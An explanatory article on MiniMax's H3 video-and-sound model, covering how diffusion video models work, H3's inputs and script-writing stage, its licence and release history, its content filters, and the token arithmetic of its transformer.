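# MiniMax H3: how the video model generates and edits, and how it compares with rivals

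## What MiniMax H3 is and how AI video models work

MiniMax H3 is an AI model that generates short video clips with dialogue, sound effects and music. Users can describe a scene in words, or supply pictures, video clips and audio recordings with a note on what to take from each. H3 can also edit existing videos from written instructions. MiniMax, a Shanghai company listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, develops H3 as well as language, speech and music models. It aims H3 at commercial work such as advertising, online shops, product design and games.

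According to the model card, the data sheet MiniMax published with the model, clips last 4 to 15 seconds and run at 24 frames a second. The default resolution is 768p (768 pixels on the shorter side), and a further processing step raises it to 2K (1,440 pixels on the shorter side in the usual shapes). Those shapes range from a very wide 21:9 through square to 9:16, the shape of an upright phone screen. Sound is stereo at 32 kHz, or 32,000 samples a second in each channel, compared with 44,100 on a music CD. Characters can speak 11 languages that MiniMax describes as stable: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. Other languages work to varying degrees. A MiniMax user guide gives a minimum length of 5 seconds, so the shortest clips may not be available everywhere.

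### How a video model works

A digital video is a very long list of numbers. Each pixel needs three, for red, green and blue, so a square ten-second clip at 768 pixels a side and 24 frames a second holds about 425 million, not counting sound. Predicting each one directly would take an enormous amount of computing, and much of it would be wasted because most of a frame repeats the frame before it.

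Most current video models therefore work on a compressed version, made by a two-part network called an autoencoder. The encoder turns the video into a much shorter list of numbers, called a latent, and the decoder reconstructs the video from it. Developers train the two parts together to minimise the difference between the original and the reconstruction, so the latent has to hold the information the decoder needs. Each position in the latent represents a small block of the picture over a few consecutive frames, which preserves the video's rough layout. H3's latent has 128 times fewer numbers than the raw picture. A separate autoencoder compresses the sound waveform. Compression loses some detail, and small lettering is especially vulnerable because a slight error can make a letter unreadable.

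Generation happens entirely in latents, and it starts from random numbers. To train the model, developers take the latent of a real clip, mix it with random noise, and train a network to work out how to undo the mixing. In one common version of the method, which researchers call flow matching, the mixture is

x = (1 − t) · z + t · n

where z is the latent of the real clip, n is the noise, and t runs from 0 (the clean clip) to 1 (nothing but noise). The network receives x, the value of t and a written description of the clip. It has to predict n − z, which is the direction that leads from the clip to the noise. Developers repeat this over huge numbers of clips and values of t, and adjust the network each time to shrink its error.

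To make a new video, the process runs backwards. The system draws fresh noise, sets t to 1, and has the network predict the direction. It then moves a small step the opposite way and repeats until t reaches 0, which leaves the latent of the new video. A single large step would produce something like a blur, because when t is 1, many different clips fit both the noise and the description, and the network's best prediction is something like an average of them all. Each small step rules some of them out. Broad layout and movement tend to settle early, and texture and edges late. Models that work this way are called diffusion models. Each step requires another run of a very large network, so much of the effort to speed them up goes into using fewer steps.

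The description influences every step, but often too weakly. A standard remedy is classifier-free guidance, in which the system makes one prediction with the description and one without it, then amplifies the difference the description makes. The output follows the request more closely, but the network has to run twice per step. The downloadable H3 weights avoid the second run because MiniMax trained them to produce the guided result directly.

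Users can also steer the process with pictures, clips or sounds, which the network receives in encoded form alongside the noisy latent. Video developers therefore distinguish four tasks. Text-to-video uses words alone. In image-to-video, the user supplies the first or last frame. In reference-to-video, the user supplies files from which the model should copy a face, a camera movement or a voice. In video editing, the model changes part of a supplied clip and keeps the rest.

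H3 and most of its rivals make the predictions with a transformer, the kind of network that underlies chatbots. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and small patches of the latent in a video model. A ten-second clip comes to tens of thousands of tokens. Each token is a list of numbers that the transformer updates at every layer.

The updating depends on an operation called attention, through which every token can draw on every other. For each token the network computes three short lists: a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with the keys of all the tokens, turns the match scores into shares that add up to one, and gives that token the correspondingly weighted average of the values. In symbols, the share that token i gives to token j is

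softmax(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

where d is the length of the lists and softmax is the function that converts scores into shares. A patch that shows a hand in the eighth second can in this way draw on the patches that showed the same hand in the second, and on the word "glove" in the description. Much of what viewers notice as consistency, such as a face that stays the same face after a cut, depends on this.

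Attention also takes a lot of compute because the number of token pairs it compares grows with the square of the sequence length. A clip twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. This is one reason models compress video so heavily, and probably one reason clips still last seconds rather than minutes.

Once the noise is gone, the decoders turn the finished latents back into pixels and a waveform. Many earlier systems produced silent video and left the sound to a separate model. H3 generates sound natively, meaning that one transformer predicts the latents of picture and sound together.

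### From Hailuo to H3

MiniMax sold its earlier video models under the name Hailuo. The company says it built the system from scratch for Hailuo 01, then made the architecture more efficient and improved the quality and scale of the data for Hailuo 02. In its release log, MiniMax (2026) dates Hailuo 02 to June 18, 2025, with clips of up to 10 seconds at up to 1080p, and Hailuo 2.3 to October 28, 2025, with better body movement, facial expressions and physical realism. H3 followed nine months later. AdGreetz, which offers H3 to its customers, still lists it as Hailuo 03.

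H3 is more a redesign than a refinement. Developers had been building separate expert models for generating images from text, editing images, and copying a subject or style from a reference image. Voice, sound effects and music were also separate fields, and video was divided into even more tasks. MiniMax says it changed course because this approach limited creators to what the specialised models allowed, and because the models generalised poorly when each was trained on only some of the possible tasks.

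So MiniMax trained H3 on all of these tasks together, from as early in training as it could. The mix included making images from text, video with stereo sound from text, and sound from text, with voice, effects and music pooled together. MiniMax also added what it calls generalised reference and editing, where each example pairs source material with a target and describes in ordinary language how the two relate. These descriptions aren't limited to a fixed set of tasks. In its own demonstration, MiniMax asks H3 to take a Hitchcock-style camera movement from a video, have the character in a picture sing, and match the vocals to a recording. When separate models handled separate tasks, no single model would have covered that whole request.

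The argument is plausible, and it has a precedent in language processing, where broadly trained models replaced many single-purpose systems. But MiniMax's launch post includes no experiment comparing a jointly trained model with specialised ones of the same size, so it is hard to judge from the post how large the benefit is. The downloadable version also still splits the tasks between two sets of weights, one for text-to-video and for clips that start or end on a given frame, and the other for work with reference files.

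### The parts, the release and what came after

A request to H3 passes through up to three parts:

- H3-Context-IR turns the user's words and files into a detailed written script.
- H3-Base, the 33-billion-parameter transformer with its encoders and decoders, generates picture and sound from that script at 768p.
- H3-Regenerate-2K runs the 768p clip through the model again, together with the original inputs, to make a 2K version.

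Only the middle part of the system, H3-Base, is open for download. H3-Context-IR runs on MiniMax's servers and depends on several other hosted models, which is why the company says it left it out of the release. MiniMax has promised to release H3-Regenerate-2K when it is ready. For now, developers can use both through MiniMax's API, which lets other companies' software send requests to its servers. Someone who runs H3-Base alone has to write the script without MiniMax's help and is limited to 768p.

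MiniMax launched H3 on July 31, 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *MiniMax发布全模态生成模型H3* (2026), and released the weights on August 3, according to 第一财经's *通用视频模型MiniMax H3正式开源* (2026). The licence excludes users in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea unless they obtain separate permission. MiniMax's *Any License Question Ask here!* attributes this limit to unsettled regulation and copyright litigation with Hollywood studios. The licence also restricts commercial use to companies with less than $20 million in revenue, as The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model* reports. The API is open to customers worldwide.

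At launch, MiniMax also said it would soon share a full technical report. MiniMax's *New Releases* list, which runs to mid-November 2026, doesn't include one, and *H3-World* (2026), a research paper from September, cites H3 by its page on the code-hosting site GitHub. So most of what outsiders know about how H3 was built comes from the launch post and the model card. These describe the design in some detail but leave out much of what a technical report would normally contain, such as the amount of training data and the results of trying alternatives.

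The same list shows no newer general video model from MiniMax. According to Releasebot's *MiniMax Release Notes* (2026), the company then released a music model, Music 3.0, on August 13 and a language model, M3.1 Flash, on October 19. Other versions of H3 have also appeared since the summer. 爱范儿's *实测 MiniMax H3 Image* (2026) lists one of them, H3 Max, among the derivatives based on the open weights.

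The closest thing to a successor to H3 is H3-Image, an image model that MiniMax released on the night of November 10, again with open weights. It generates images from text, works from up to 16 reference images, and edits images. MiniMax says it produces an image of 4,096 by 4,096 pixels in under ten seconds. A press release in 财经网's *MiniMax H3-Image 开源，10秒内生成4K图像* (2026) describes it as H3 with the audio branch removed, leaving H3's text encoder and a diffusion transformer with 33.1 billion parameters in 50 layers. MiniMax changed little of the video model's architecture to make an image model, which fits its case for training the tasks together, though H3-Image also had further training.

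MiniMax has named three priorities for its next video model, all areas where it finds H3 lacking: a larger network, finer visual detail, and integration with the abilities of its M-series language models.

### The main rivals

Closed models had long dominated video generation before H3, and most of its competitors are still closed. One competitor, Seedance 2.5 from ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, came out within days of H3's launch. The Decoder reports that it makes 30-second clips with built-in sound, twice H3's maximum length. Its predecessor, Seedance 2.0, is still a common point of comparison.

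Google has two rival models. Veo 3.1, from October 2025, belongs to its older line of dedicated video generators. Gemini Omni Flash is named after Google's general-purpose Gemini family and competes with H3 in both generating and editing video with sound. Kling 3.0 comes from Kuaishou, which runs one of China's largest short-video apps. Alibaba's Wan 3.0 belongs to a series whose early versions also had open weights.

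## What H3 accepts and how it turns a request into a script

Every request to H3 must include a written prompt of up to 7,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 English words. Users can also attach files, giving each one a role such as first frame or reference video. These roles determine which kind of generation H3 performs.

### Text, frames and reference files

With text alone, H3 has to fill in everything the prompt leaves open. In image-to-video, the user supplies the first frame, the last frame, or both. MiniMax's *H3 Prompt Writing* (2026), a set of instructions for AI assistants that write prompts, tells the assistant to develop the clip forward from a given first frame. If the user supplies only the last frame, the assistant has to infer a plausible opening that leads to it. If the user supplies both, the assistant has to describe a continuous path from one to the other.

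A supplied frame becomes part of the finished video, while reference files give H3 material to copy from. The limits in the table come from MiniMax's developer page *Create H3-Context-IR Task* and the model card.

| Input | Number | Length | Size per file | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Always required | Up to 7,000 characters | – | Text |
| First and last frame | Up to 1 of each | – | 30 MB | JPG, PNG, WEBP, HEIC or HEIF |
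| Reference images | Up to 9 | – | 30 MB | As for frames |
| Reference videos | Up to 3 | 2–15 seconds each, 15 in total | 50 MB | MP4 or MOV, 24 to 60 frames a second |
| Reference sound clips | Up to 3 | 2–15 seconds each, 15 in total | 15 MB | WAV or MP3 |
| All reference files together | Up to 12 | – | – | – |

The separate limits add up to 15 files, which is more than a single request can include. The 15-second totals mean that three reference videos can average at most five seconds each. Images and videos must measure between 256 and 5,760 pixels on each side, and the longer side can be at most 2.5 times the shorter. vLLM's *MiniMaxAI/MiniMax-H3*, a guide to running the downloaded model with the open-source program vLLM, lists the same limits.

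MiniMax also limits the whole request to 64 MB. Programs can include a file in the request, but they must encode it as text, which makes it about a third larger. A 50 MB video would grow to about 67 MB, and MiniMax's servers would refuse it. MiniMax recommends putting large files online and sending their addresses instead.

The choice of mode also affects the video's aspect ratio. According to MiniMax's reference page for video requests, a text-only request must specify one of the six standard ratios. If the user supplies a first or last frame, the video takes that image's ratio, and H3 ignores any other ratio in the request. With reference files, users can choose a ratio or leave the choice to the system.

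A request can contain frames or reference files, but not both. For example, an advertiser with a finished picture for the opening shot and a recording of an actor's voice can't set the picture as the first frame and also supply the recording. They could submit the picture as a reference image and write that the clip opens on it, but H3 would have to recreate the picture, and details might change. The two downloadable sets of weights are split the same way, which probably explains the rule.

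The other rule is that sound can't be the only reference. A musician who wants a video for a song must also attach at least one image or video, such as the album cover.

### What a request leaves open

A single-sentence request in MiniMax's launch post combines the Hitchcock movement from a video, a character from a picture and vocals from a recording. A Hitchcock movement usually means a dolly zoom, in which the camera moves towards or away from a person while the lens zooms the opposite way. The person stays the same size while the background seems to stretch or close in.

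H3 has to take one thing from each file, leave out most of the rest and combine what it takes, although the user doesn't mention any of this in the sentence. The video shows a subject and a place, but only its camera movement is relevant. The picture has its own background and lighting. The camera movement must now centre on the singer, whose mouth must follow the recording.

H3-Context-IR has to settle these questions before H3-Base starts. The model card lists its tasks as parsing the instruction, connecting material across media, understanding order in time, and reasoning about the result. Applied to the launch example, the work would go roughly like this:

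1. It reads the request and the files. For the video, this means following how the view changes from beginning to end, since a single frame contains no camera movement.
2. It connects the words to the files. "The character" is the person in the picture, and "the vocals" are the voice in the recording.
3. It works out how the pieces fit together in the new clip. The singer takes the place of whatever the camera was filming, and the singing follows the timing of the recording.
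4. It fills in what the user left out, such as the setting, the light and the singer's gestures.
5. It writes the result as a script in the format that H3-Base accepts.

MiniMax doesn't disclose which models do this work or how it arranges them. But developers can request the script by itself and read it before generating any video. In the documentation's sample response, the job took 29 seconds.

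### The starship captain

The best public example is a text-only case in the model card. MiniMax's documentation prints in full what appears to be the same request, a 32-word description of a teaser for a space opera. A female captain stands alone at a huge window while the last fleet gathers and jumps away in a blinding flash. The bridge shakes, and she is left behind.

H3-Context-IR turns the request into a script of about 380 words with three fields. The longest, integrated_multimodal_description, describes the clip's picture, action and speech shot by shot. The second describes the overall soundscape, including background noise and physical sounds. The third covers non-diegetic music, which the audience hears but the characters don't.

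The model card's script is for a 10-second clip, and the documentation has another for a 5-second clip. Comparing them shows which details the user supplied and which H3-Context-IR added.

| | Script for 10 seconds | Script for 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Shot 1 | Medium wide shot, slow push in, captain seen from behind | Wide shot, slow push in, captain seen from behind |
| Captain | Late 40s, athletic, black hair with silver streaks | Late 40s, slender, swept-back silver hair |
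| Bridge | Consoles with amber displays | Consoles with cyan light |
| Fleet | Dark grey warships, blue thrusters | Dark grey warships, orange thrusters |
| Cut to shot 2 | At 4.5 seconds, to a close-up of her face | At 2.8 seconds, to a medium close-up in profile |
| Ending | She clenches her jaw and closes her eyes | She is alone in shadow before a black void |
| Soundscape | Low hum, rising whine, boom, creaking metal, hum again | Engine throb, beeps, boom, clattering panels, quiet hum |
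| Music | French horn over strings, silent right after the jump | Brass and strings, then one held cello note |

Both scripts include everything in the user's sentence. Some of the added details also match, such as the captain's age and the warships' dark grey color, but others differ, such as her build and hair. Because H3-Context-IR could produce a different woman each time if left to fill in the details, someone who wants the same captain in several clips has to describe her in the prompt or attach a picture.

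The scripts also contain instructions that few users would think to write. Each script times the cut to the thousandth of a second and identifies the woman in shot 2 as the captain from shot 1, so that H3-Base doesn't introduce a second person. The soundscape follows the same order of events as the picture, with the boom at the moment of the flash. This matters because H3-Base generates picture and sound together from the same text.

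For the 10-second case, MiniMax reports that H3-Context-IR took in 5,650 tokens and produced 2,915. Both counts far exceed the visible text, since the 32-word request is about 40 tokens and the 380-word script perhaps 500. The input probably also includes long, fixed instructions, and the output probably includes intermediate reasoning or drafts that the user never sees. The 5-second script used more output tokens (3,426), so the amount of hidden output doesn't simply increase with clip length.

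Attaching files raises the token counts. In another of the model card's cases, the user attaches a first frame of a ramen bowl with a family blurred behind it, and asks to shift the focus to the people and add steam to the bowl. That request took 12,800 input tokens and 10,022 output tokens. A case with a reference video and a voice recording took 33,323 input tokens and 5,976 output tokens.

The ramen script is nearly 700 words long, and most of them describe things already in the picture. It lists the toppings, places the chopsticks and lantern, and identifies several of the seven family members by their clothes. H3-Base also receives the picture, but the written descriptions connect each visible person to an action. For example, the man in the navy shirt leans forward, and the woman in dark grey picks up food. The script also has the family talk silently, presumably to stop H3-Base from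 inventing speech, since the user supplied no lines. It adds music the user didn't request, played on acoustic guitar and a Japanese koto.

That addition shows that automatic detail can include things the user doesn't want. Users who want no music or a still camera are safer saying so. MiniMax's reference page lists a setting called prompt_expansion_mode for H3 Max, a later variant, with "balanced" as the default. The name suggests that H3 Max users can influence how much the system adds.

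### Camera terms, voices and labels

ComfyUI Wiki's *MiniMax H3 Official Skills* (2026), a summary of MiniMax's guide to writing scripts for text and frames, describes a camera movement by type, amplitude and speed, such as a push in with small amplitude at slow speed. *The actual correct system prompt for IT2V*, a set of instructions that a user wrote for other language models, lists the types, including pushing in, where the camera moves closer, and zooming in, where only the lens changes. A dolly zoom needs both a camera move and a zoom, in opposite directions.

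For dialogue, the script gives each speaker a number, describes the voice, names the language and puts the exact words inside special markers. The number is meant to keep each voice with the same speaker throughout the clip. In an example from the guide, quoted by hum-ma in *Possibly a small mistake in docs/VIDEO_PROMPT_WRITING_GUIDE_base_en.md*, speaker S1 is a young woman with a quiet, breathy voice. hum-ma points out that the example later labels two children S1 and S2, which may be a mistake because the young woman is already S1.

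When a request includes reference files, its script has six sections instead of three. They define the subjects, summarise the clip, state what H3 should keep from each source, describe the shots, and then cover soundscape and music. Labels such as Subject 1, Picture 1 and Audio 1 link every statement to a particular file.

An example in MiniMax's guide uses a photograph of a coffee shop. The script defines the room as Subject 1 and lists its brick wall, orange sofa, patterned pillows, neon sign and wooden table. It then marks Subject 1 as fully preserved, and the shot descriptions show how the room appears on screen. In the discussion thread *Some question about VIDEO_PROMPT_WRITING_GUIDE_ref_en.md*, a user asks why the same details appear three times. They are repeated because the definition establishes what the label means, the next part specifies what may change, and the shot description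 places the subject in the scene.

According to the same thread, the room still counts as fully preserved if one shot shows only the coffee table, because the camera has moved closer. "Partially preserved" applies when the user wants some feature of the source changed, left out or only partly used. Using that label for the close-up could lead H3-Base to change the room. According to the reply, the structure and consistent labels matter, but nobody has to copy the template word for word.

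For the launch example, the script would define the person in the picture as a subject to preserve, take the camera movement from the video and the vocals from the recording, and then describe the singer in the new shot. Scripts for edits use the same six sections but put more emphasis on what must not change.

### Training on the same kind of description

The scripts work because MiniMax trained H3 on similar text. A conventional caption describes only the video a model should learn to make, such as a woman singing on a stage. That is enough for text-to-video, but it can't teach a model how to use a reference picture, because the caption doesn't mention one.

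MiniMax therefore expanded its captions beyond the target video. They also describe how the source material relates to that video and how the pieces of source material relate to one another. They cover picture and sound together, across several shots where necessary. MiniMax calls this approach Contextual Omni Representation and says in its launch post that H3's ability to follow a wide range of instructions comes from it.

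A training example might pair a photograph of a woman in a red coat with a clip of her running through the rain in the same coat. A caption of this kind would identify the woman and the coat as coming from the photograph, and the street, the rain and the running as new. During training, the network receives the photograph and the caption and has to reproduce the clip. Copying everything from the photograph or ignoring it would increase the network's error, which is lowest when it carries over only what the caption attributes to the photograph. After enough examples with different relations between photograph and clip, the network can respond to new relations.

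Writing such captions by hand would be very slow, so MiniMax built dedicated models and an automated process to produce them. Most source material takes around 100,000 tokens of analysis, which the process reduces to an average of about 4,000. H3 has to process the description along with the video, so a long analysis would add computation to every training step. The finished scripts in the model card are much shorter than 4,000 tokens, however, and MiniMax doesn't explain the difference.

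At generation time, H3-Context-IR does a job similar to captioning, but harder because the clip doesn't exist yet. It has to choose details that the captioning process could see in a finished clip, such as the captain's hair colour and the moment of the cut. MiniMax describes the two systems in separate documents and doesn't explicitly state that they use the same format. But according to the model card, H3-Context-IR converts requests into "a form that H3 can readily understand", which is probably the form H3 learned from.

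Because tasks are described in language instead of chosen from a fixed menu, copying a voice as well as a movement takes only one more sentence in the script. Users can ask for relations that no developer listed in advance, as long as words can express them and H3 was trained on something similar enough.

Users still have to choose between frames and reference files, though, and the summary in a reference script can open with task labels such as "video editing" and "audio reference". MiniMax gives no measurements of how much the richer captions improve the results. Its explanation is plausible and fits the demonstrations, but the demonstrations can't separate the effect of the captions from that of the larger training mix. H3-Base also may not use every file as the script describes. *Can MiniMax-H3 Reason About the Physical World?* (2026) tests this separately.

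### Running H3 without H3-Context-IR

People who download H3 don't get H3-Context-IR, the script writer. H3-Base still accepts an ordinary prompt, but the model card calls H3-Context-IR critical to output quality. The *Spec field reference* from minimax-h3-spec, an independent summary of H3's specifications, says the same prompt produces different results on a home computer and on MiniMax's service partly because the hosted version rewrites the prompt first.

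OpenH3-IR is a free program that writes H3 scripts with a language model of the user's choice. Its developer ran one request twice, first with the original sentence as the prompt and then with a full script, keeping the reference picture, settings and starting noise the same. The request was for a woman to walk onto a wet gantry in the rain and stop when she sees the city below. With the original sentence, she walks towards the camera for half the clip and away from it for the rest, and never stops. With the script, she walks out along the gantry, and after five seconds the video cuts to a close-up of her looking down at the city.

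The developer says both clips look good, so the script mainly improved the direction of the scene. This is a single pair of clips from someone promoting a script writer. The developer says other runs show the same pattern, with effects ranging from mild to large, but doesn't say how many runs there were.

Complaints from users suggest the same thing. In the thread *Very bad prompt adherence*, one person writes that H3 ignores their prompts and makes almost everything look like a TV ad. They say it fails even when asked to show someone looking at a flower and then at a cat. Another user replies that H3 follows prompts better than any other open model they have tried, as long as the prompt is in the right format. The first user then confirms that they hadn't used H3-Context-IR and says they will try the advice. It isn't clear from the thread whether it helped.

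MiniMax offers two substitutes. Developers can send a request to its servers, get the script back and generate the video on their own machines. Or they can write the script themselves using MiniMax's two guides, one for text and frames and the other for reference files. In August 2026, MiniMax also packaged the guides as a "skill", a folder of instructions that an AI assistant can load before writing a script. The skill works without a connection to MiniMax and came with eight others for particular styles, including product advertisements, papercraft animation and music videos with subtitles.

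Volunteers have tried to copy H3-Context-IR. ComfyUI Wiki's *MiniMax H3 Prompt Rewriter LoRA* (2026) reports that a team called Lightx2v adapted Qwen3.6-27B, an open language model from Alibaba, to turn short prompts into H3's three-field format. The first version handled only text and, even when heavily compressed, needed about 16 GB of graphics memory on top of what H3 requires. Within two weeks, Lightx2v released a smaller version with 8 billion parameters that also works from images, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *MiniMax H3 Prompt Rewriter LoRA 8B* (2026).

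OpenH3-IR checks the language model's writing against more than a hundred fixed rules, which catch errors such as a wrong label or a cut after the end of the clip. It keeps dialogue out of the language model, which could paraphrase it, and inserts the user's exact words at the end. Users can choose among four levels of invention, from "restrained" to "extreme". In a test with a car rolling into a showroom, the restrained version had two shots and no music, while the extreme one had three shots, more camera movement and a musical score.

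H3's clips rarely have the exact length a user requests, so cut times need checking. The number of frames has to equal 17n + 5, where n is a whole number. At 24 frames a second, a request for 10 seconds produces 243 frames, or 10.125 seconds. Eight seconds is the only whole-second length in H3's range that fits exactly. Even a small difference can matter to someone cutting a video to music.

MiniMax's hosted system is designed to fill gaps in these tools. The language model behind OpenH3-IR can process images but not audio, and its developer warns that such models confidently make up descriptions of music they can't process. Users therefore have to describe each recording themselves, which for the launch example would mean writing down how the singer sounds.

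A long script adds little computation. OpenH3-IR's developer estimates that one full-size reference picture takes about ten times as much computation to process as the entire script, and advises people to write long prompts and attach few files.

### How MiniMax screens requests

MiniMax checks requests automatically before it generates a video. According to the model card, the filters cover the text, images and videos that users submit, as well as the scripts that H3-Context-IR writes. They may block material that appears unlawful, pornographic or in breach of someone else's rights. The card doesn't list sound recordings among the inputs checked, although a copied voice or song can raise the same legal problems.

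A blocked request returns an error. The example in MiniMax's documentation includes a code number and says that the video description contains "sensitive content", but doesn't identify the offending words. This could make some refusals hard to understand. Because the filters also check the finished script, a detail that H3-Context-IR added might trigger them even if the user's prompt was harmless. MiniMax acknowledges that the filters sometimes block acceptable material and miss material they should catch.

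The filters work only on requests that reach MiniMax's servers. Someone who runs H3-Base at home with a script from OpenH3-IR or another local tool sends nothing to the company, so MiniMax cannot block the request. The licence still prohibits unlawful use.

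## How H3 generates picture and stereo sound together

H3-Base encodes the finished script and any supplied files. It then generates the picture and sound latents together from noise, normally in 49 passes, and decodes them into frames and a waveform. Ordinary video software packs these into an MP4 file.

Suppose someone asks for a 15-second video at 1,344 by 768 pixels, H3-Base's native widescreen size. A woman slams a car door in a wide shot, then says "We're late" after a cut to a close-up. The bang has to come when the door shuts, her lips have to match the words, and the street noise should continue across the cut.

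### Encoding the script and the pictures

The script first goes through Qwen3-VL-32B, an open language model from Alibaba that also processes images. H3-Base uses Qwen3-VL-32B's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token, rather than any text the model could write. According to the model card, these come from the 50th layer, where each token has a list of 5,120 numbers. By that depth, the list for "slams" also reflects context from the words around it, such as who slams what.

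MiniMax doesn't explain why it chose that layer. A common reason for not using the final layer is that a language model's last layers specialise in predicting the next word, which a video model doesn't need.

Input pictures reach the transformer by two routes. Qwen3-VL-32B processes them along with the script, which helps connect "the woman" in the text with the person in a photograph. The visual autoencoder also compresses them, preserving details such as the exact shape of her face. Videos take both routes too, but Qwen3-VL-32B gets only two frames a second, according to the code notes in *Add MiniMax-H3*, which added H3 to the open-source library Diffusers. A quick gesture may therefore reach the transformer only through the autoencoder.

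Sound reaches H3-Base only through an audio autoencoder, because Qwen3-VL-32B can't process audio. If a user supplies a recording, H3-Base receives the compressed waveform and any description of it in the script.

### From frames to tokens

The visual autoencoder compresses a video by a factor of 16 in width and height and roughly 4 in time. A frame of 1,344 by 768 pixels becomes a grid of 84 by 48 positions, each with 24 numbers, or channels. H3-Base then groups neighbouring positions into two-by-two blocks, giving 42 by 24 tokens, or 1,008 per latent frame. Each token covers 32 by 32 pixels.

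A 15-second clip at 24 frames a second has 360 frames. Fourfold compression in time would reduce these to 90 latent frames, or 90,720 tokens, but the real total is higher for two reasons. H3 can only make clips of 17n + 5 frames, so it rounds 360 up to 362. It also compresses time a little less than fourfold. In *Video DeltaNet*, Xi, Xie and colleagues (2026) prepared 345-frame training clips for a modified H3, and each came to 102 latent frames instead of the roughly 86 that fourfold compression would give.

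Based on the reported figures, the autoencoder seems to process video in groups of 17 frames, storing the first frame of each group alone and the other 16 in sets of four, which makes five latent frames per group. A 362-frame clip has 21 full groups and five leftover frames, which make two more latent frames, so it needs 21 × 5 + 2 = 107 in total.

| For a 15-second request | Simple estimate | With H3's frame rules |
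|---|---|---|
| Frames | 360 | 362 |
| Latent frames | 90 | 107 |
| Tokens per latent frame | 1,008 | 1,008 |
| Picture tokens | 90,720 | 107,856 |
| Sound latents, both channels | 1,200 | About 1,206 |

The documentation of SGLang, a program for running models on servers, supports the higher count. It lists about 104,000 tokens for the 345-frame clip, including text and sound, and the same calculation gives 102,816 for the picture alone. Because of the extra latent frames, the compression for a whole clip is closer to 108-fold than to the 128-fold implied by the model card's factors.

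MiniMax says in its launch post that the new autoencoder brings a fourfold gain in effective sequence length. It doesn't name the baseline, but the number matches a common older design, in which the autoencoder compresses 8 times in each direction and each token covers 16 by 16 pixels after the same two-by-two grouping. With that design, the 15-second clip would need 4,032 tokens per latent frame and more than 431,000 in all, and attention would require 16 times as many comparisons as with H3.

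The drawback of this saving is that each token has to represent four times the area, so fine lettering or a distant face may fall within a handful of tokens. Very small pictures are an extreme case, as tests with *h3-metal*, an independent program that runs H3 on Apple computers, show. At 256 by 256 pixels, the picture is only 8 by 8 tokens, and the program's developer recommends that size only for quick previews. At 128 by 128, or 4 by 4 tokens, the developer couldn't get a recognisable subject at all. MiniMax built H3-Base for much larger pictures, so the unfamiliar size probably explains part of the failure.

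MiniMax tried to limit the damage by designing latents that preserve detail and are easy for the transformer to predict. The second property matters because an autoencoder can restore its input very accurately yet store it so irregularly that valid latents are hard for a generator to produce. After training the encoder, MiniMax trained a new transformer decoder to reduce the compute needed for decoding and improve the restored picture. The company reports both improvements but gives no measurements.

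### Two channels of sound

The sound autoencoder turns each second of an audio channel into 40 latents. Each latent covers 25 milliseconds, or 800 samples, and holds 32 numbers, so the latents contain about 25 times fewer numbers than the original audio. A clip requested at 15 seconds lasts 15.083 seconds after rounding, or about 603 latents per channel.

Sound makes up only around 1 percent of the sequence, but it has a finer time scale than the picture. A latent frame usually covers four video frames, or a sixth of a second, which is long enough for a car door to shut. The latent frame therefore has to encode the movement within those four frames, so that the decoder can show the door closing in the right one.

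The same encoder and decoder process the left and right channels separately. MiniMax doesn't say whether the two channels then enter the transformer as separate tokens or share tokens. Diffusers' code accounts for the number of channels when it lays out the sequence, which suggests separate tokens, with about 1,206 audio tokens for the clip. Sharing tokens would reduce that to about 603 and hardly change the total token count.

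Because the left and right channels are compressed separately, the transformer has to model the relation between them. People locate a sound partly by its loudness in each ear and partly by which ear it reaches first. Loudness differences should survive the autoencoder fairly easily. Differences in arrival time are easier to lose because they last less than a thousandth of a second, which at 32,000 samples a second is at most about 20 of the 800 samples in one latent. If the autoencoder reconstructs the two channels with slightly different errors, the position of a sharply placed sound could become blurred. A voice in the centre is a demanding case because both channels should be almost identical.

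In *Nice work, will the training recipe opensource soon?*, the user DDDPG tested the autoencoder by compressing and restoring existing recordings. The phase coherence between channels, a measure of how well their relative timing survives, was 0.956, where 1 would normally mean perfect agreement. Distortion was about 10 decibels below the signal, which means the error had about a tenth of the signal's energy. The error may be less noticeable to a listener than that suggests, because the measurement includes small waveform shifts even when nobody can hear them. The test suggests that the autoencoder preserves most of the stereo image, but it didn't measure whether the transformer puts generated sounds in the right place.

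MiniMax says all the audio H3 generates with video is native stereo. H3 depends on its training data to match the position of sounds to the picture. A model trained on stereo clips can learn that a car's engine gets louder on the right as the car drives to the right. It can also learn the conventions of film sound, where dialogue often stays in the centre even when the speaker stands to one side.

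### A single transformer

H3-Base puts the text, sound and picture tokens into one long sequence. The same network handles ten-second and fifteen-second clips, with or without a supplied first frame. Any supplied frame or reference file joins the sequence as extra tokens. The program discards them after the last pass and sends only the new clip's latents to the decoders.

The transformer has 50 blocks, according to *Simplifying and Improving On-Policy Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion* (2026), whose experiments include H3. vLLM's guide lists 52, possibly because it includes small blocks that process the text beforehand. Each block contains an attention layer, where tokens exchange information, and a feed-forward layer, which transforms each token separately. In each layer, H3 uses the same weights for text, sound and picture, which is known as a single-stream design. An alternative design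 uses separate networks for picture and sound, connected by extra attention layers.

MiniMax says the architecture it used for Hailuo 02 had significant advantages, but it dropped that design for H3 to avoid complicating a model meant for many kinds of input. H3's simpler design fits the aim of training on all tasks together, since a new combination of files needs no new branch of the network. MiniMax hasn't published a comparison of the two, so outsiders can't tell how the change affected quality.

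#### Position in time and space

Attention by itself ignores order. If the network had no information about position, it couldn't distinguish the door before the slam from the door after it. H3 uses rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. For two tokens at positions p and p′, the match score becomes

R(p)q · R(p′)k = q · R(p′ − p)k

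where R is the rotation. The right-hand side contains only the difference between the positions, so the network can learn a relation such as "just after" or "slightly to the left" once and apply it anywhere in the clip.

H3 uses three position coordinates: time, height and width. LMSYS's *MiniMax-H3 on 8×H200* (2026), an account of running the model, reports that each attention layer makes 56 comparisons in parallel, each with queries and keys 128 numbers long. The rotation encodes position in 96 of those numbers, and the other 32 carry no position information. MiniMax doesn't specify how it sets the coordinates of sound tokens, but the network needs sound and picture on a common time scale to match a bang with a closing door.

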